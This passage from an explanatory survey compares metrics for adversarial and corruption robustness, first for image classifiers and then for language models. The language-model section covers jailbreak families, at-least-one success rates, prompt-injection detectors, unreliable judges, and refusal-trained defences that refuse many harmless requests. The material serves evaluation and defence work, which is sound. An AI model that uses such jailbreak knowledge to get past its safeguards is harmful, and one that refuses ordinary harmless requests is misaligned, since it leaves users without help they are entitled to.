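| l_∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l_∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l_∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2, budget 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
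| l_2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the l_∞ training budget from 4 to 16 increased UAR(l_∞) from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only l_∞ attacks would have chosen the model that did worse on unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues suggest that training at large budgets fits the model too closely to l_∞ changes.

Raising the l_2 training budget from 600 to 2,400 also reduced clean accuracy by about eight points but raised mUAR by more than ten, so lower clean accuracy alone does not explain the fall in mUAR. Training on both norms together took twice the compute of l_2 training and reached an mUAR of only 50.9.

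### The competitiveness ratio

MultiRobustBench's main score follows from Dai and colleagues' game, in which the learner wins by coming close enough to the best available model. The competitiveness ratio (CR) makes that comparison with accuracy. For each attack P in the test set K, it divides the model's accuracy by the best achievable accuracy, acc*(P). The benchmark then reports the average and the lowest of these ratios:

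$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Dai and colleagues set acc*(P) to the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 models trained directly on the attack, so a model with a better architecture can score above 100 on that attack.

CR can be much more sensitive than UAR to small changes in accuracy under strong attacks, because CR divides first and then averages, while UAR adds up accuracies before dividing. Take an invented model with accuracies of 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 1.1% at the six JPEG budgets above. Its UAR is 49.4, and the average of its six ratios is 53.8. If the last accuracy drops from 1.1% to zero, UAR falls only to 49.1, but the average ratio falls to 37.2. That drop in accuracy has almost no practical importance,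 since guessing among 100 classes would achieve about 1%.

Dai and colleagues object that mUAR can still be biased by difficulty because it weights all attack types equally. But UAR already divides by each attack's own reference, so it differs from CR mainly in how it weights budgets within each attack type. UAR gives more weight to budgets that a good model can withstand, while CR weights all budgets equally. CR is therefore more informative about strong attacks, but less reliable when the reference accuracy is close to chance.

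Other variants compare the model's average with the average reference, or its lowest accuracy with the lowest reference. The first is the same as UAR when applied to a single attack type. Dai and colleagues found that it kept the order of the top three models on the average leaderboard. The second reversed the top three on the worst-case leaderboard, so two reasonable ways to normalise the worst case can rank different models first.

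### MultiRobustBench's results

Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. They did not have to run every attack separately. For each image, they used a binary search to find the smallest perturbation that caused an error, which gives the result at all 20 strengths. These were the leading models in 2023:

| Leaderboard | Place | Training | Clean accuracy | CR |
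|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | Meta Noise Generator, three norms, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | 2 | l_2 attacks, a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | 3 | Meta Noise Generator, three norms | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | 1 | Perceptual attacks with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | 2 | Perceptual adversarial training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
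| Worst case | 3 | Manifold regularisation, no attacks | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The best average ratio was 67.76 and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. A worst-case ratio of 3.30 means that one attack reduced even the leading model's accuracy to at most 3.3%, so its union accuracy over all the attacks is also at most 3.3%.

A useless model that labeled every CIFAR-10 image a frog would top the worst-case leaderboard, because its ratio could never fall below 10. Dai and colleagues saw the same effect during training. An untrained network predicts at random, so it starts with about 10% accuracy on the worst attack. The worst-case ratio of their l_∞-trained models then fell quickly over the first 50 passes through the data. A worst-case score should therefore always appear next to clean accuracy.

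The hardest attacks were Elastic and StAdv, which both warp the image by moving pixels. No model averaged more than 38.48 against Elastic or 50.35 against StAdv. The best model against Elastic ranked seventh on the average leaderboard, and the best against StAdv ranked sixth, so a developer worried about warping would learn little from the top of that leaderboard.

The choice of score also affects advice about training. With perceptual adversarial training, more passes through the data generally raised the average ratio and lowered the worst-case ratio. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average but left the worst case about the same, because the model improved on l_p and JPEG attacks and got worse on StAdv and recolouring. Larger ResNets often had lower ratios than smaller ones, although earlier research found that larger networks help against a single l_p attack.

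MultiRobustBench's website has separate rankings for the average and worst-case ratios, using the same attacks as the paper. Visitors who expect only some of these attacks can recompute the scores for that subset, but this does not change the official ranks.

### The stability constant

The stability constant (SC) is meant to detect models whose accuracy drops suddenly just outside the attacks they trained on. It compares an attack P_1 that the learner trained on with another attack P_2 of similar difficulty:

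$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{\substack{P_1\in K_{\text{learner}},\;P_2\in K\\ 0<|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Here s(P) is the strength of attack P, which the benchmark measures as the error of a ResNet-18 trained directly on it. The tolerance α is three percentage points. If two attacks differ in strength by two points and the model's accuracy on them differs by 30 points, the ratio is 15. SC is the largest such ratio, and a lower SC is better.

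The published values are much larger than 15:

| Attacks used in training | Lowest SC | Highest SC |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 457.71 | 1,110.00 |
| l_∞ | 1,801.00 | 2,309.50 |
| All three norms | 1,494.00 | 2,502.00 |
| Perceptual attacks | 4,947.00 | 5,823.00 |

Accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 points, so an SC of 5,823 must come from two attacks whose strengths differ by less than 0.02 points, or no more than two images in the 10,000-image test set. Retraining the reference models could easily change the strengths by more than this, so the SC depends heavily on which attacks happen to have almost equal strengths.

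The website advises comparing SC only between models with the same training attacks. Such models have the same known attacks, so they share the same pairs and small denominators. Within each of the l_2, l_∞ and perceptual groups, variation regularisation has a lower SC than the corresponding basic method, as its designers intended. Comparisons between groups are much less meaningful. For example, manifold regularisation has an SC of only 1.75, but it trained on no attacks, so clean images are its only starting point and few attacks are close to them in strength. Its SC falls to zero when α is one point.

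### What makes two scores comparable

A score can only be compared with another if readers know how the evaluator produced both. A report should include at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every attack, with its version and number of steps | Dai and colleagues trained a model with an average ratio of 69.14, higher than the leaderboard's 67.76, but they tested it with weaker l_p attacks to save compute |
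| Whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer | Kang and colleagues' attacks aim at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error |
| Every budget, with its units | An l_2 budget of 2,400 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 is 9.4 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| The formula and the weights | The order of PCGrad and CAS depends on how much the l_p attacks count |
| The reference accuracies, and the network behind them | A weaker reference network raises every normalised score |
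| The images, and whether all attacks used the same ones | An evaluator cannot compute a union from results on different images |
| Clean accuracy and the level of guessing | A model that gives every image the same answer can look robust |
| What the developer trained and tuned on | The same attack can be unseen for one model and familiar to another |
| The spread between training runs | A lead of 0.2 points may be due to chance |

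If the attacker can switch attacks freely, union accuracy is the most relevant summary, preferably over a fixed set of attacks that other evaluators also use. A weighted average is better when the evaluator has evidence about how often each condition occurs, as a camera operator might have for fog and snow. Normalised scores are most useful for finding where a training method falls short of what direct training can achieve.

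Evaluators do not have to choose one of these scores if they publish a table with a 1 or a 0 for each image under each attack, showing whether the model classified it correctly. For 10,000 images and 180 attacks, the table would take up about 225 kilobytes. Readers could use it to compute the average, the lowest accuracy or the union for any subset of the attacks.

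## Unseen attacks and noisy input in language models

Text models also face attacks, including unseen ones, and natural noise, but the image setup does not fully apply to them. There is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to text, and when a model writes a free-form answer, an evaluator needs some way to decide whether an attack succeeded.

### Families of attacks instead of norm balls

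An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but a word can't be changed by a similarly small amount. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on a training method for language models, therefore defines text attacks by sets of allowed texts, such as all rephrasings of a request. These sets have no budget ε, and nobody can list all the texts in them.

Norm balls can be defined inside a language model, which converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A developer can run PGD on the embeddings during training. This is fast, but most of the altered embeddings do not correspond to any text that a user could type.

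For text, an "unseen" attack usually means one from a held-out family, a group of similar attacks, none of which the developer used for training or tuning. People choose the boundaries between families, so a report has to list both the attacks used in development and those held out.

The goal of robustness can also differ between image classifiers and chatbots. An image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly. For a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as avoiding harmful output whatever the prompt.

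### A spam filter trained on two attacks

Spam filters resemble image classifiers in that both choose between fixed labels. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) limited most of their attacks by rules instead of a norm. The attacker could alter only common spam words, usually by one character each, and had to leave links and contact details intact. The researchers also sent messages between real phones to check which of the less visible changes survived delivery. Those made by one attack, Reordering, did not, so its results are useful only for comparison with earlier work.

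They trained three versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification. One saw no attacks, one saw two (inserted letters and invisible characters), and one saw the full range. These are the shares of altered spam messages that each version caught, with some figures in the "two attacks" column worked out from the published gaps:

| Attack held out from the two-attack version | Class | No attacks | Two attacks | Full range |
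|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Same | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letters | Same | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Similar characters | Same | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced words | Same | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Swapped letters | Same | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Reordering | Other | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Homoglyphs (look-alike letters from other alphabets) | Other | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

The two-attack version was at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained one on the five attacks of the same class. Across classes, the gap was 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 for homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers well within a class but unevenly beyond it.

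The raw gaps overstate this contrast. The same-class attacks barely affected even the ordinary model, so their gaps could hardly have been large. Training on two attacks closed about two-thirds of the distance between ordinary and full training for both reordering and homoglyphs, half for spacing, and more than 90% for the other four attacks.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined the classes. They put homoglyphs in a different class from both training attacks, but elsewhere in the study they group them with invisible characters, as changes that people cannot see. Under that grouping, the largest gap would be within a class.

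All the messages in this test were spam, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. The fully trained version wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate messages, but if 5% of all messages are spam, about one in seven messages it flags will be legitimate.

### The at-least-one success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chatbot answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak works. *MixAT* also reports an "at least one" rate (ALO), which counts a request as broken if any attack in the set succeeds. Let b_{i,k} be 1 if attack k succeeds on request i, and 0 otherwise. Then

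$$\mathrm{ALO}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k b_{i,k},\qquad 1-\mathrm{ALO}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k\,(1-b_{i,k}).$$

The second expression is union accuracy, with requests in place of images and safe responses in place of correct labels.

The researchers tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 40 harmful requests. They used six kinds of jailbreak and also the plain request, which they counted as a seventh attack. GCG is a family of optimised attacks and PAP a family of persuasive paraphrases. The mean column is calculated from the seven separate rates:

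| Training | GCG | PAP | Mean of seven | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (trained on GCG) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 21.1 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT (trained on altered embeddings) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| MixAT (paraphrases and altered embeddings) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

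R2D2 resisted the attack it was trained against on every request, but for 77.5% of them at least one other attack succeeded. The mean success rate per attack was only 21.1% because different attacks succeeded on different requests. MixAT did worst against GCG, an attack its basic version was not trained on.

With 40 requests, each is worth 2.5 points. The two MixAT versions differ by only three requests, too few to separate them with confidence, but MixAT leads R2D2 by 25 requests.

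The last column is the counterpart of clean accuracy. It is needed because a chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect at-least-one rate of zero. R2D2 refused many requests too, answering only a third of the harmless ones.

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the number of tries matters, as it does for randomised image defences. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten responses to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the harmfulness scores ran from the lowest possible value to the highest. Testing only one response per prompt can therefore badly underestimate how harmful a response an attacker could get by asking again.

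### Tests that hold out whole families

Hu and colleagues tested several refusal-trained models on 100 harmful requests and five attacks. The older defences had not trained on one of these, called Inpainting. The version of MixAT with some GCG did very well on the other four attacks and very badly on this one:

| Model | Highest rate on the other four attacks | Inpainting | At least one of the five |
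|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 75% | 75% |

In MixAT's own evaluation, the same training method had at-least-one attack success rates of 15.0% and 5.0% on these two base models. The figures are not strictly comparable because the requests and some of the attacks differ. Still, most of the increase comes from one new attack family.

Hu and colleagues suggest that older defences learn to resist prompts that exploit one model's quirks, whereas Inpainting prompts are closer to natural language and work on many models. Their method trains on such prompts and lowers the at-least-one rate to 36% for Llama and 18% for Qwen. This improvement is not evidence of robustness to unseen attacks, because Inpainting is a seen attack for that method.

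*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found much better transfer. Its defence rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, compared with 96.58% after training on three jailbreak families. These averages could hide a weakness against a particular attack. MixAT with GCG also stopped about 97% of the four attacks other than Inpainting, but that result did not predict how it would perform against Inpainting.

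Some systems use a separate detector to flag suspicious prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained one to recognise prompt injections, instructions that try to take over a model's behaviour. Its accuracy was 100% on a random split of the data, but fell to 75.5% with three attack types held out. In the random split, training and test prompts came from the same templates, so the 100% score did not measure how well the detector handles new types of attack.

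A detector tested on a held-out dataset may still have seen the same families of attack in training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on the internal activations of language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well on random splits just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

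Fomin then held out whole categories, with these accuracies:

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in emails, documents or tool output | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The two datasets of plain harmful requests are similar, so training on one prepared the detector for the other. In the other two categories, the datasets probably had so little in common that holding out one made detection almost as hard as holding out the whole category.

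Splitting attacks into seen and unseen by date keeps researchers from choosing a convenient split. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that accept images, fixed its defence prompts before adding four of its eleven attacks. All four use images, while most of the earlier seven use text, so the researchers also compared image attacks alone to separate the effect of newness from that of format. They then repeated their main analysis eleven times, leaving out one attack each time, which is a useful check for any at-least-one score. They found that their conclusion about the union depended heavily on a single attack.

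All these tests use fixed sets of attacks, and defences that looked strong on such sets have failed against adaptive attacks. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which twelve recent defences failed this way.

### When the judge is wrong

An evaluator can check an image label automatically. For chatbot responses, the usual judge is another language model, which labels each one harmful or safe. If the true share of harmful responses is t, and the judge flags a share s of the harmful responses and a share f of the safe ones, the measured rate is

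$$m=s\,t+f\,(1-t).$$

With t = 10%, s = 90% and f = 10%, the measured rate is 18%, almost twice the true one.

Counting an attack as successful if at least one response is flagged as unsafe magnifies the judge's false alarms. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. An image attack can only overestimate robustness, by missing errors, but an attack on a chatbot can also underestimate it, because the judge may flag safe responses.

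*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that the automated judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and safe responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The researchers then corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected one. That attack collects many responses, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

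The sample left out every response that StrongREJECT rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge, so these results do not mean that judges are close to guessing in general. For the same reason, the correction does not account for harmful responses that the judge missed. Hu and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, so their 77% may be too high. But false alarms would have to be far more common under Inpainting than under the other attacks to explain the whole difference.

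A paired test can remove some of the error. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, both plain and in the form of eleven known jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 points. If s and f are the same in both conditions, the measured gap is

$$m_{\text{attack}}-m_{\text{plain}}=(s-f)\,(t_{\text{attack}}-t_{\text{plain}}),$$

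so the constant part of the false alarms cancels and the gap comes out slightly too small. But judges' accuracy varies with the attack, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found, so the cancellation is only partial.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. This cannot happen in a worst-case image test, where the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to understand the altered request or refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. *MixAT* counts the plain request as one of the attacks, which prevents a model from gaining credit this way in an at-least-one score.

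### Typing errors, paraphrase and degraded images

Ordinary errors in human writing corrupt text much as fog and blur corrupt images. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typing errors to several tasks at increasing rates. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of the Qwen models fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest rate. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy barely changed at a 10% error rate. The researchers suggest that typing errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification. Larger models did better overall, but typing errors lowered their accuracy too.

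Other kinds of noise also have uneven effects. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which adding irrelevant sentences to maths problems sharply increased errors, although telling the model to ignore those sentences could help. Advanced models handled minor grammar mistakes but not severely garbled text.

Paraphrase can be either noise or an attack, just as fog can be random or optimised. It is noise when a user happens to word a question unusually, and an attack when someone searches for wording that gets past a refusal. An evaluator can measure robustness to noise by averaging results over ordinary rewordings, and robustness to attack by counting a request as broken if any rewording works. Hu and colleagues point out that models that resist elaborate attacks can still fail on simple, natural rewordings,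 so the averaged test is worth running even for safety. In both tests, evaluators should check that the changed text still means the same thing, since a typing error in a number can change the answer to a maths problem.

Image corruptions also apply to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Evaluators could score GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LAION-C because each answer is one of 16 classes. Scoring is harder when a model has to describe a foggy street or read a blurred receipt, because the evaluator needs a reliable judge. If the blur has erased the receipt's total, the right response is to say that the total is unreadable.

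### Which image metrics carry over

| Image metric | Use for language models |
|---|---|
| Union accuracy | Carries over as one minus the at-least-one rate, if every attack uses the same requests and the judge is reliable |
| Average accuracy over attacks | Carries over, and can still hide one attack that nearly always works |
| Clean accuracy | Becomes accuracy on ordinary tasks, plus the share of harmless requests that the model answers |
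| Accuracy at each corruption severity | Carries over to typing-error rates when the task has answers that can be checked |
| Scores relative to a reference model | Possible, but only comparable if evaluators agree on the reference model, attacks and judge |
| Accuracy at an l_p budget, and smallest successful perturbation | Does not carry over to prompts, because distances between embeddings do not measure changes to text |
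| Certified accuracy within an l_p ball | Does not carry over directly; a proof would need a defined set of texts, such as a fixed list of word substitutions |
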